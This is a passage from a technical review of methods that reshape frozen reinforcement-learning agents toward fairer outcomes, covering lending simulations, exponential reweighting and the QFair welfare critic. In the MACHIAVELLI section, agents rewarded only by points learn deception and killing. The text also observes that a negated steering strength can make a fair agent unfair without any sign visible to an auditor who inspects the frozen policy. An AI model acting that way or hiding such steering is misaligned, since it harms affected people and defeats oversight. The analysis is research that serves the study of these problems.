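| 30 | 0.7 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
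| 50 | 0.4 | −2 | −60 |

A bank that maximises profit lends to the top 20, which raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. Lending to the top 50 would raise it by 12.75 points. Each loan after that reduces the gain, which reaches zero at about 71 loans.

Now suppose the majority makes up 90% of all applicants, and 80% of the majority have a 0.9 chance of repayment, while the other 20% have a 0.4 chance. Under demographic parity, the bank's profit on the majority outweighs its losses on the minority, so it lends to 80% of each group. The minority's average score then falls by 5.25 points. Under equal opportunity, the bank lends to about 85% of the minority, and their average score falls further, by 8.4 points.

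Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each improve, preserve or lower the average score of the group they should protect, and that neither is always better. Profit maximisation never lowers the average, as long as the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a higher score. They also ran the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of black applicants. When it cost ten times as much, parity did not lower their average, because the bank lent less to everybody. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either case.

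A welfare score that counted loans made today would repeat the mistake of demographic parity. Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximising the disadvantaged group's gain in credit score, subject to a cap on the bank's lost profit. This requires a causal model of how a decision changes the outcome. Many causal accounts of fairness also require a model of how group membership affects the other variables, but a bank may not have even the first model. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) replaces this causal model of decisions with historical data on what happened to people after an existing classifier's decisions. A critic trained on recorded episodes applies the same approach over many steps.

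### When the fairer policy is better for everyone

Later effects can also favour fairness. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) start with lending policies that each give fairness a different weight. On the existing data, every policy is a reasonable compromise, because any gain in fairness leaves the bank worse off. The researchers then let each policy change the applicants' scores and evaluate the policy on the resulting population.

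Some of the less fair policies are bad choices, because a fairer one on the list does at least as well for both the bank and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. This happens because lending to applicants just below the bank's cut-off costs the bank very little, and those who repay come back as better customers. On the same credit data, Valdrighi and colleagues subtracted 150 points for a default and 50 for a refusal, and measured fairness by the rejection rate of the worse-off group. When repayment added 37.5 points, every fairness weight below about 0.09 was a bad choice in this sense. This threshold rose to 0.19 when repayment added 75 points and to 0.27 when it added 150.

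The result depends on the fairness measure. When Valdrighi and colleagues minimised the gap between the groups instead, the bank also refused more white applicants. Its losses on this larger group outweighed the gain, and ignoring fairness gave the bank its lowest loss.

The choice of performance measure also matters. In one test, credit scores fell by 150 after a default and could never rise. Lending to more black applicants made them less creditworthy, yet the bank's accuracy improved because applicants it would once have been wrong to refuse were now correctly refused. An operator who judged the fairer policy by accuracy would mistake this harm for progress. Profit on the loans made was not misleading in this way. Both this study and the one by Liu and colleagues follow the population for a single round, so neither shows the effects of repeated lending.

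### Outcomes that nobody observes

Correcting a sequence of decisions also depends on data that earlier decisions produced. A bank gets no repayment records from the people it refuses, so it knows least about the groups it has refused most often. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue that treating all refused loans as likely defaults makes this exclusion worse. They consider a policy that is more likely to grant a loan when the prediction is uncertain, so that the bank learns from the result. In their simulations, even simple exploration improved fairness measures with no explicit fairness constraint and no loss to the bank.

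A critic for welfare scores has the same problem, because its estimates are likely to be worst for the people the base policy neglects, and the correction depends on those estimates. The random actions added in the offline phase help, but Lee and colleagues warn that random exploration can be legally risky. Two people with the same features may get different decisions, which could breach non-discrimination law even if the policy is better for their group as a whole. Hardt and colleagues' coin tosses carry the same risk, as does any shaped policy that randomizes decisions about loans or jobs.

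### Never favour the worse action

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, build long-run effects into the definition of fairness. In their setting, actions stand for choices that affect people, such as which applicants to hire. Let Q*(s, a) be the long-run value of action a when the agent acts optimally afterwards. A learning algorithm is fair if, with high probability, the following holds in every state and every round:

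if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a'), then the probability of a is at least that of a'.

The algorithm must never favour an action over one with a higher long-run value, and it must give equally good actions equal probabilities. It can sacrifice immediate reward for later reward. It doesn't have to favour the better action, so choosing uniformly at random is always fair.

This rule makes learning extremely slow. Jabbari and colleagues prove it with a chain of n states, in which one action moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give 1. Until the agent reaches the last state, it has no evidence about whether moving forward is better, so a fair algorithm must choose between the two actions with equal probability. With 20 states, reaching the end takes 19 forward moves in a row, which happens after about a million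 steps on average. The time grows exponentially with the number of states, whereas ordinary algorithms need only polynomial time.

Allowing slightly unequal probabilities for equally good actions doesn't remove the exponential growth. A better relaxation forbids favouring one action over another only if the favoured action's long-run value is lower by more than a margin, α. Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm for this version whose learning time is polynomial in the number of states, but still exponential in 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

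An operator with a frozen policy avoids this cost, because the agent has already learned without the restriction. But the shaped policy can still break the rule. Suppose action a has a higher Q* than a'. Under exponential reweighting, a' becomes more likely than a exactly when

λ × (score of a' − score of a) > log( π0(a | s) / π0(a' | s) ).

For the van's base policy, the right-hand side is log 9, or about 2.2. An hour with Ana is always worth one job more than an hour with Ben, so under the rule the operator can raise Ben's probability to 0.5, but not to the 0.6 that would equalise the average returns. The contract for 8 jobs a day needs a probability of only 0.4, so it is compatible with the rule.

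The rule is even stricter when two actions are equally good, because it requires them to have equal probabilities. Suppose Ben moved next door to Ana, so that an hour with either brought 3 jobs. Favouring whoever was behind would then not reduce the reward, but it would still break the exact definition at any strength above zero. The relaxed version allows it for any positive α.

These conflicts have two causes. The definition measures merit by the agent's reward, so serving Ana all day satisfies it. It also applies to the probabilities at each step, not to what people have received by the end of the day. In the original van example, tossing a fair coin every hour satisfies the definition. Alternating strictly between Ana and Ben gives the same average returns and guarantees them every day, but it violates the definition in each of Ben's five hours.

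## How base probabilities and scores are combined

Policy shaping began as a way to teach game-playing agents with feedback from people. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues studied an agent that learns while a person watches and occasionally labels its last action "right" or "wrong". Earlier methods mostly turned such labels into extra reward, so a researcher had to decide how many points a "right" was worth. The best number depended on the game and on how often the person made mistakes. Griffith and colleagues instead treated each label as evidence about which action is best.

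### Multiplying two policies

Suppose each label is correct with probability C. For each action a in a given state, let Δ(a) be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If exactly one action is best, Bayes' rule makes the probability that it is a proportional to

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

These probabilities form a second policy, inferred from the feedback alone. The method multiplies each action's probability under this policy by its probability under the agent's own policy, then rescales the products so that they sum to one.

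For example, suppose the van's agent gives Ana 0.9 and Ben 0.1, C is 0.8, and a person has labelled serving Ben "right" once. The feedback policy is then 0.2 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben. Multiplying the two policies gives 0.18 for Ana and 0.08 for Ben, so Ben's probability rises to 0.31 after normalization. A second "right" raises it to 0.64.

In the reviews of *Policy Shaping* published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer objected that multiplying the two policies gives them equal weight even if one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that each distribution already reflects its own reliability. For example, if C is 0.5, the labels are no better than coin flips, so the feedback policy is uniform and multiplying by it changes nothing.

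The feedback policy is proportional to exp(λΔ(a)), with λ = log(C / (1 − C)), so the 2013 rule is already exponential reweighting. The score Δ(a) is the net number of "right" labels, and the strength λ depends on how much one trusts the person, C (λ is about 1.39 for C = 0.8).

Griffith and colleagues tested their method on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated person whose error rate they could control. They compared it with two earlier methods of using feedback to influence the agent's choices. Action biasing adds a bonus for good feedback to each action's value and picks the action with the highest total. Control sharing sometimes chooses the action from the feedback alone and otherwise lets the agent choose. The scores below show the gain over an agent without feedback, as a share of the largest possible gain. In the tests with imperfect feedback, the simulated person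 commented on half of the actions and was right 80% of the time.

| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, imperfect feedback | Frogger, imperfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Action biasing did better than multiplication in Pac-Man when the feedback was imperfect. Control sharing has a more basic flaw, according to Griffith and colleagues: the agent can never use both sources of information in the same decision.

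The Bayesian argument for multiplying doesn't apply to a frozen policy. In the 2013 method, the agent's probabilities are estimates of how likely each action is to be the best one. But a PPO agent that serves Ana with probability 0.9 isn't 90% sure that serving Ana is best. A welfare score also isn't further evidence about which action best meets the base policy's training objective, because it measures a different goal. Exponential reweighting therefore needs a different justification, which the KL divergence provides.

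### The derivation for one state

Take a single state, and let f(a) be the welfare score of action a. The operator wants a high expected score but also wants to stay near the base policy, so the problem is to choose probabilities p(a) that

maximise Σ p(a) f(a) − (1/λ) Σ p(a) log( p(a) / π0(a) ), subject to Σ p(a) = 1.

The second sum is the KL divergence from the base policy, and 1/λ is the price of each unit of it. To handle the condition that the probabilities sum to one, add it to the objective with a multiplier, ζ. This gives the Lagrangian:

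L = Σ p(a) f(a) − (1/λ) Σ p(a) log( p(a) / π0(a) ) + ζ (1 − Σ p(a)).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(a) is zero:

f(a) − (1/λ) [ log( p(a) / π0(a) ) + 1 ] − ζ = 0.

Multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

log p(a) = log π0(a) + λ f(a) − (1 + λζ).

The last term is the same for every action. After exponentiation it becomes a common factor, and the condition that the probabilities sum to one fixes its size. The result is

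π'(a) = π0(a) exp(λ f(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(b) exp(λ f(b)), summed over all actions b.

The solution is unique because the expected score is linear in p and the KL divergence is strictly convex. The exponential is always positive, so no probability can become negative. An action that the base policy never takes still has probability zero.

Siddique and colleagues limit the KL divergence from the base policy instead of penalizing it with a fixed weight. The Lagrange multiplier on this limit equals 1/λ, so a tighter limit means a smaller λ. Because the limit applies to the average over all states, the same λ applies in every state. The policy therefore changes a lot in states where the actions' scores differ widely and hardly at all where they are similar.

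The derivation starts from the advantage, which is the action value Q minus the average value V of the state under the base policy. Using Q instead gives the same probabilities because V doesn't depend on the action. Replacing Q by Q − V multiplies every term in the numerator and in Z by exp(−λV), which cancels. The same holds for any constant added to all the scores, so only the differences between a critic's scores for different actions need to be accurate.

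### A worked example

Suppose an agent has three actions with base probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and welfare scores 0, 1 and 2. The action it likes most is thus the worst for welfare. At λ = 1, the unscaled weights are

- action 1: 0.70 × exp(0) = 0.70
- action 2: 0.25 × exp(1) = 0.68
- action 3: 0.05 × exp(2) = 0.37

They sum to 1.75, and dividing by this total gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

| λ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Expected score | KL from base |
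|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 2.79 |

Each extra point of score multiplies an action's odds against another by exp(λ). As λ increases, action 2 first gains probability from action 1, then loses it to action 3. The expected score rises with little KL divergence when λ is small. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.20 to the expected score and 0.05 to the divergence, while raising it from 2 to 5 adds 0.58 to the score and 1.68 to the divergence. As λ grows without limit, the probability of action 3 approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log 20, about 3.

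The effect of a given λ depends on the unit of the score. If the operator counted welfare in half-points, the scores would be 0, 2 and 4, and λ = 0.5 would produce the row now listed for λ = 1.

### Averaging and removing actions

A weighted average is the obvious alternative. The operator first turns the scores into a policy of their own with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and rescales the results to sum to one. For scores of 0, 1 and 2, this policy, q, is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The shaped policy is then

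π'(a) = (1 − α) π0(a) + α q(a),

with α between 0 and 1. Another option is to remove every action whose score is below a cut-off and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

| Rule | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Expected score | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential reweighting, λ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Average, α = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Average, α = 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.53 |
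| Removal of scores below 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.20 |

For a given expected score, exponential reweighting always has the smallest divergence, because it is derived by optimising for this. To reach a score of 0.81, averaging needs an α of about 0.38 and has a divergence of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for exponential reweighting. To match the score of 1.17 from removal, exponential reweighting needs a divergence of only 0.71. The smaller divergence is an advantage only if KL divergence is a good measure of what the operator wants to preserve.

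If all three actions have the same score, exponential reweighting returns the base policy, but averaging at α = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, because q is then uniform and half of the decisions are random. Averaging can also make the agent often take actions that the base policy almost never takes. Suppose the base probability of action 3 were 0.0001, perhaps because it usually ends in disaster. With α = 0.5 the agent would take it a third of the time, whereas exponential reweighting at λ = 1 would keep its probability below 0.001.

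Averaging has the same effect as choosing at random, at every step, whether to draw the action from the base policy or from the scores, with the averaging weights as the probabilities. This makes it a form of control sharing, which performed worst of the three methods in the 2013 tests.

Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, tested how a bad steering signal affects frozen agents that control simulated robots. They steered each agent with a second policy trained for a new goal. Their multiplicative rule raises the two policies to powers that sum to one, then multiplies them. Its most likely action is the same as that of exponential reweighting with the logarithm of the second policy as the score. When they replaced the second policy with a random one, the multiplicative rule earned an average return of 1,499.8, close to the 1,410.5 of the frozen agent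 alone, while their additive rule earned 164.2.

The random policy spreads its probability widely, so multiplying by it changes little. A steering policy that was wrong but less spread out did more damage. With noise added to its parameters, multiplication earned only 639.6 and the additive rule only 362.0. This comparison also differs slightly from the one facing an operator with a list of actions, because the additive rule averages the centres and widths of two bell curves rather than the probabilities themselves.

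Staying close to the base policy doesn't always preserve its reward. In one of the harder tests by Hossain and colleagues, a frozen agent that controlled a simulated walker scored 4,920. With 90% of the weight on that agent, the multiplied policy scored 78, and episodes ended early. Small changes to single actions can ruin a long sequence that depends on precise timing. Allocating van hours is less sensitive to such changes, since giving one hour to Ben doesn't make the next hour with Ana less useful.

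Removing actions is the right method for absolute prohibitions. Exponential reweighting makes a harmful action rare, but an agent that acts a million times will still take an action with a probability of 0.001 about a thousand times. Removal leaves no action to choose when every available action falls below the cut-off. It also ignores score differences above the cut-off, so action 2 remains five times as likely as action 3 even though action 2 scores lower. The operator can combine the two methods by removing the forbidden actions first and then reweighting the rest.

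### Changes in the published algorithms

Before using the welfare scores in the formula, Siddique and colleagues' algorithm subtracts the mean score of the available actions in each state and divides by the standard deviation. Only the division affects the probabilities. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and at λ = 1 the shaped policy is 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. Scores of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 become the same standardized values and so produce the same shaped policy, whereas using them raw would have left the base policy practically unchanged.

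With only two actions, standardisation preserves only the order of the scores, so the better action always gets +1 and the worse one −1. At λ = 1, Ben's probability therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.45 whenever serving him scores higher, whether the difference is twenty jobs or a rounding error in the critic. λ also no longer corresponds to a single KL penalty weight, because dividing by the standard deviation is equivalent to using a different λ in every state. The paper's hyperparameter tables omit the values of λ, so readers cannot tell how far the shaped agents moved from their base policies.

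The best argument for standardising comes from work on language models. In *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026), a frozen model proposes seven continuations of a text, and three learned scorers rate them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Within a set of seven, the standard deviation was typically 0.0050 for the harmlessness scores and 0.0008 for the honesty scores. Adding the raw scores with equal weights would give honesty less than a tenth of the influence. Turning standardisation off lowered a combined measure of quality, safety and honesty from 0.741 to 0.524. Karmakar and colleagues note that this test removed standardisation everywhere at once, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of making the three scorers comparable.

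That argument is weaker for a single welfare critic, because a welfare score has a meaningful unit, such as jobs, while the scale of their scorers is an arbitrary result of training. A small spread in welfare scores in some state means that the choice there hardly matters. An operator who only wants a convenient range for λ could divide the scores by a single standard deviation computed over many states, which would preserve the differences between important and unimportant decisions.

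The algorithm by Siddique and colleagues can also depart from the derivation in its base policy. It adds λ times the score to a "base signal" and applies softmax to the sum. This is exponential reweighting if the signal is log π0. PPO and A2C provide log-probabilities, but a DQN agent has only action values and normally takes the action with the highest one. Putting these values into the softmax creates a new base policy. With two hours left, the van's action values are 5.9 for Ana and 4.9 for Ben. A DQN agent with these values would always serve Ana, but softmax gives her a probability of 0.73 and Ben 0.27. If the reward counted half-jobs, the action values would double and the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. So λ = 0 no longer restores the trained agent, and the base policy depends on the unit of the reward.

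Siddique and colleagues also allow the agent to take the action with the highest total instead of sampling, which avoids the problem. For a DQN agent, this is action biasing again, with a welfare score in place of human feedback. But the agent's choice in a given state then changes only when the strength λ crosses a threshold. In the three-action example, the agent always takes action 1 when λ is below 1.03, action 2 when it is between 1.03 and 1.61, and action 3 when it is above 1.61, so raising λ from 0 to 1 has no effect in that state.

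Always taking the top action is also unstable when two candidates are nearly tied. Karmakar and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error in the scores can then reverse the choice, while sampling probabilities change only in proportion to the error. At λ = 1, an error of 0.015 in each of the first two scores is enough to change the top action from 1 to 2, but under sampling it moves less than one percentage point of probability. The drawback of sampling is that it sometimes selects bad options. Karmakar and colleagues report that it occasionally chose mildly harmful text when a refusal would have been right, and they suggest applying a harm cut-off before sampling.

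### A test on ten text games

The most detailed test of averaging is in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It uses MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games in which the player reads a scene and picks one of several actions. Annotations mark actions that involve, for example, killing, deception or unfair treatment. The games often reward such actions, so an agent that learns to collect points also learns to take them.

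Mujtaba and colleagues chose ten games that cover all the types of violation they studied and trained a separate agent on each for 50,000 steps, with points as the only reward. The base policy was a softmax of the action values each agent learned. For each type of violation, they also fine-tuned a small language model on other games from the collection to classify whether an action in a scene is a violation of that type. At each step, the method applies softmax to the classifier's outputs, negated if the aim is to avoid the violation, and averages the result with the base policy. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute this averaging to the 2013 paper by Griffith and colleagues, who actually multiplied the two distributions.

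"Fairness" here is a label on single actions, such as discrimination or preferential treatment by the player's character, rather than a measure of how returns are distributed. This is a narrower meaning than in the rest of the literature on fair agents. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and violations (lower is better) relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100.

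| Agent | Points | Fairness violations | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Base agent | 29.67 | 171.73 | 162.05 |
| Average, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 99.92 | 100.1 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 11.9 | 89.85 | 94.7 |
| Trained with a harm penalty | 27.65 | 120.55 | 105.70 |
| Chooses by the true labels | 13.1 | 22.64 | 82.3 |

Each shaped agent targets one type of violation. The fairness figures come from the agent that targets fairness, while the points and total violations are averages over all the targets.

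At α = 0.5, fairness violations fall by 42%, but the agent loses about half of its points. The base agent earns 17.7 points more than a random agent, which earns 11.98, and the shaped agent keeps only a fifth of that margin. The agent trained with a harm penalty keeps almost nine tenths of it and still removes most of the excess violations. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that shaping outperforms the training penalty on ethical behaviour, and the violation scores support this. But the penalty looks much better on the trade-off between violations and points, avoiding about 25 units of fairness violations for each point lost, compared with about 5 for shaping.

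This isn't surprising, since an agent trained with the penalty can look for routes through a game that are both profitable and harmless. The shaped agent has to use action values that assume it will keep playing ruthlessly. But the penalty requires a new training run for each game, with the weights on each kind of harm fixed in advance, and an operator with a frozen agent can't retrain it.

The trade-off is also unfavourable because the score falls most steeply at low α. The agent is already down to 19.2 points at α = 0.2, then declines gradually to 16.7 at 0.4 and 13.0 at 0.8. A few diverted decisions are probably enough to close off a storyline that leads to many points. The softmax of action values may also be more random than the base agent's normal choices.

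### Steering in both directions

Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the method with the sign reversed, so that it pushed the agents towards violations. They did this to show how much the method can steer the agents, but it also serves as a control experiment, because reversing the sign should produce a clearly different result if the classifier is responsible for a fall in violations.

| Violation | Classifier F1 | Base agent | Steered away, α = 0.8 | Steered towards, α = 0.8 |
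|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.026 | 171.73 | 103.12 | 101.58 |
| Killing | 0.203 | 162.21 | 74.10 | 144.41 |
| Deception | 0.435 | 141.78 | 70.58 | 158.80 |
| Physical harm | 0.613 | 180.46 | 75.47 | 145.90 |

The direction of steering makes a large difference for killing, deception and physical harm, but not for fairness, where an agent steered towards unfair actions commits about as many as one steered away from them. Both score close to the random agent's 100. Much of the fall from 171.73 to 99.92 at α = 0.5 is therefore probably due to randomness, which would improve the score of any agent that had learned to misbehave.

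The fairness classifier's poor accuracy explains why. It finds two thirds of the unfair actions, but its F1 score, which counts both missed violations and false alarms, is only 0.026 out of a perfect 1. This implies that only about one in 75 of the actions it flags is unfair. Unfair actions are rare in the games, so the classifier had few examples to learn from. The agent that chooses actions using the true labels cuts fairness violations to 22.64, so the games leave plenty of room for improvement, and better scores would probably help more than a higher α.

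The points show the same pattern. At α = 0.2, the agents earn 19.2 points when steered away from violations and 19.3 when steered towards them. The first ten points or so are therefore lost from interfering with the base agent at all, not from improving its behaviour. Exponential reweighting might avoid part of this loss, because it leaves the base policy unchanged wherever the classifier scores all actions equally, but Mujtaba and colleagues tested only averaging.

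Ten games is also a small sample. The base agent's fairness score has a standard deviation of 163 across the games, nearly as large as its mean, so a few games account for much of the average. For stealing, spying, trespassing and the pursuit of money, the improvements at α = 0.5 and α = 1 were not statistically significant.

Steering a policy away from one kind of harm can increase another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to fall as deception and spying rose, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. An operator who scores only one type of harm would miss this. The same could happen with people, since a score based only on Ben's jobs would not count what a third user loses when the van goes to him.

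Reversing the sign also undid the effect of the training penalty. Steering towards deception at α = 0.8 raised the penalised agent's deception score from 98.38 to 162.13, above the 141.78 of the agent trained without the penalty. A negative λ reverses exponential reweighting in the same way. In the three-action example, λ = −1 gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01, which is worse for welfare than the base policy. Anyone who can set the strength can therefore make a fair agent unfair without changing its parameters, and an auditor who inspects only the frozen policy would not notice.

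## Welfare scores that remember who has received what

In the text games, a classifier could score an action from the current scene alone, because a lie is a violation whatever happened earlier. A welfare score also has to depend on what each person has already received. Siddique and colleagues (2026) give a simple example. An agent has one decision left. Action 1 gives one unit to the first user, and action 2 gives one unit to the second. If the users have 10 and 2 so far, action 1 leads to (11, 2) and action 2 to (10, 3). With GGF weights of 2/3 and 1/3, these score 5 and 5.33, so action 2 is better. If the users have 2 and 10 instead, action 1 is better by the same margin.

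The state is the same in both cases, so a score that depends only on the state ranks the actions the same way in both. If the two histories are equally common, each action adds 0.5 to the GGF on average, so their scores are equal.

In the van example, a score based only on the number of hours left can lower the GGF. Under the base policy, Ana almost always ends the day ahead, so each of Ben's jobs counts 2/3 and each of hers counts 1/3. An hour with Ben then adds 4/3 to the day's GGF and an hour with Ana adds 1, so the score would favour Ben by 1/3 in every hour. With a very large λ, the van would serve Ben for all ten hours. The resulting returns of (0, 20) have a GGF of 6.7, which is lower than the 10.3 of the base policy's average returns.

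A score without memory can still equalise the average returns if the operator finds the right strength. A λ of about 7.8 does this by raising Ben's probability to 0.6. Increasing λ beyond that value reduces welfare.

### Turning welfare into a reward

Siddique and colleagues solve this by adding the running total R, the vector of what each user has received so far, to the state. If the agent takes action a in state s and the users receive r(s, a), the new total is R + r(s, a). They also replace the reward with the gain in welfare:

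gain = φ(R + r(s, a)) − φ(R).

They call the result a welfare-augmented MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next. Here is a short day for the van, again with weights of 2/3 and 1/3:

| Hour | User served | Running total | GGF | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | (3, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Ben | (3, 2) | 2.33 | 1.33 |
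| 3 | Ben | (3, 4) | 3.33 | 1 |

The gains add up to 3.33, the GGF of the final returns. This always happens, because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

[φ(R₁) − φ(R₀)] + [φ(R₂) − φ(R₁)] + … + [φ(R_T) − φ(R_{T−1})] = φ(R_T) − φ(R₀).

This telescoping sum turns a welfare function over a whole episode into an ordinary reward for each step, so standard methods for estimating action values apply.

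The score has to be the action value in the enlarged problem, which is the immediate gain plus the expected later gains if the base policy makes the remaining decisions. The immediate gain alone can favor the worse choice. In the first hour of the day, serving Ana adds 1 and serving Ben adds 0.67, although Ben is the better choice over a full day.

With exact values and a very large λ, the van would serve Ben for five hours, Ana for two, Ben for one and Ana for the last two. The day would end at (12, 12), which has the highest possible GGF. This happens because the score includes what each person has already received, so the preference for Ben disappears once he has received enough.

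### Training the QFair critic

For larger problems, Siddique and colleagues estimate these values with a neural network called QFair, which takes the state and the running total as input and outputs a score for each action. To collect training data, they run the frozen agent but replace 10% of its decisions with uniformly random choices. Afterwards they add the running total and the gain in welfare to each recorded step. The recordings remain valid because keeping a running total doesn't change how the environment responds.

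So several clients can also share the recordings. A client who prefers maximin to GGF needs a new critic, but the operator can compute the new gains from the same recordings.

The critic is trained with Expected SARSA. For each recorded step, it learns to predict a target, the gain plus the average score of the possible next actions, weighted by the data-collecting policy's action probabilities. Suppose the van has two hours left, the running total is (6, 12), and the agent serves Ana. The total becomes (9, 12), a gain of 2. In the last hour, serving Ana would add another 2 and serving Ben 0.67. The data-collecting policy, which makes 10% of its choices at random, picks Ana with probability 0.86 and Ben with 0.14, so the average is 1.81 and the target is 3.81.

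Q-learning, a better-known rule, would use the higher of the two next scores, giving a target of 4. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate values. Q-learning also estimates values for the case where every later decision maximises welfare, but the reweighting formula requires values under the base policy.

In these experiments, QFair is a larger network than the base agents. It has three hidden layers of 256 units, compared with two layers of 128 units for the PPO and A2C agents and two of 64 for DQN. It trains for 500,000 steps, half as many as a base agent. Using QFair therefore saves only a modest amount of computation over retraining in these small tasks, though it would save more if the base agent were much larger than QFair.

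At run time, the total starts at zero. At each step, the program combines the base policy's probabilities with the critic's scores at strength λ, selects an action and adds the new reward vector to the total. Neither network changes. The total resets with each new episode, so the system makes up for past neglect only within an episode. If an episode lasts one day, for example, a taxi driver who did badly yesterday starts today level with everyone else.

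### Gaps in the theory

The telescoping sum is correct, but it leads to expected welfare instead of the stated goal, the welfare of expected returns. The opening example depends on this difference, because an agent judged only on average returns wouldn't need a running total.

The 2026 paper also equates the improvement in the welfare of expected returns with the improvement in the expected sum of gains. The coin flip between two users is a counterexample, because replacing it with equal shares raises the expected sum of gains but lowers the welfare of expected returns.

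Another result, the "welfare floor", is meant to explain why a good base policy is a good starting point:

φ(E[R]) ≥ w_N × J(π0),

where w_N is the smallest GGF weight and J(π0) is the expected total reward. The proof replaces every weight with the smallest one, which can only lower the score if the returns are non-negative. For a traffic-light controller with returns of −20 and −10, the GGF is −16.7, well below the supposed floor of −10.

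With non-negative returns the bound holds, but it is very weak. It guarantees only that a policy scores at least as well as one with the same total that gives everything to one user. Returns of (30, 0), for example, have a GGF of 10, which is exactly a third of the total and so equals the bound. Shaping can still lower the GGF, because the shaped policy's bound depends on its own total.

The algorithm also doesn't match the theory. The main theorem assumes no discounting, and an extension covers discounted returns by shrinking the rewards before they enter the running total. But the published training rule also multiplies the later scores by a discount factor, γ. If γ is below 1, the gains no longer add up to the final welfare. With γ = 0.9, the three-hour day above gives a sum of 3.01, while serving Ben, then Ana, then Ben gives 2.98, even though both orders lead to the same returns of (3,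 4). The hyperparameter tables list a γ of 0.99 or 0.95 for the base agents and none for the critic, so readers can't tell how much this matters.

### Fair at the end or fair throughout

A sum of gains depends only on the final distribution. In the ten-hour schedule above, Ana waits five hours for her first job, and the day still gets the best possible score. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) object to judging fairness only at the end. They compare two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. In one plan, the first country receives 20,000 a month for two months, and then the second country does. In the other, both countries receive 10,000 every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 under either plan, but the first plan leaves the second country with no vaccine for the first two months.

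Suppose welfare is the smaller of the two countries' totals. If the agent's reward were the monthly gain in welfare, the rewards would add up to 40,000 under both plans. Alamdari and colleagues instead reward the agent with the level of welfare at each assessment. With monthly assessments, these levels add up to 60,000 under the first plan and 100,000 under the second.

They distinguish four kinds of fairness by when it is assessed. Long-term fairness is assessed only at the end, periodic fairness at regular intervals, and anytime fairness at every step. Bounded fairness is assessed at points that depend on the process, such as each time another million vaccines have been delivered. QFair as published is designed for long-term fairness. An operator with a quarterly target could train a similar critic on welfare at the end of each quarter, but the critic would also need the time left in the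 quarter as an input.

Alamdari and colleagues train new agents instead of reweighting frozen ones, but one part of their method would help QFair. Their algorithm, FairQCM, makes extra copies of each recorded step with different running totals. An hour with Ana brings her 3 jobs whatever she and Ben have had before, so a program can replace the total (9, 0) with (0, 10), compute the new gain, and add the result to the training data without running the van again.

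QFair needs this because the base policy produces very lopsided data. The critic's 500,000 steps would correspond to 50,000 days for the van. With the added random actions, Ben gets 14% of the hours, so only about three of those days would begin with five hours for him, as the best shaped day does. The critic would therefore have to extrapolate its scores for the situations that a strong correction leads to.

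Alamdari and colleagues simulated a shop that bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and gives it to one of five customers. Each customer is at the counter 80% of the time, and a doughnut for an absent customer goes to waste. The reward was a version of log welfare. Among DQN agents with different kinds of memory, FairQCM reached higher welfare than both an agent with the same running totals but no extra copies and a recurrent network, which learns its own summary of the past. FairQCM came first again in a lending task with two groups of applicants, where the bank also had to reach a profit margin of 10%.

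Some of this advantage may come from extra computation, since in the doughnut task FairQCM learned from batches of 2,048 steps, while the agent with plain running totals learned from batches of 64. The comparison still supports the idea when environment data are scarcer than computing time, which is usually true for an operator with a deployed agent.

### When episodes are long

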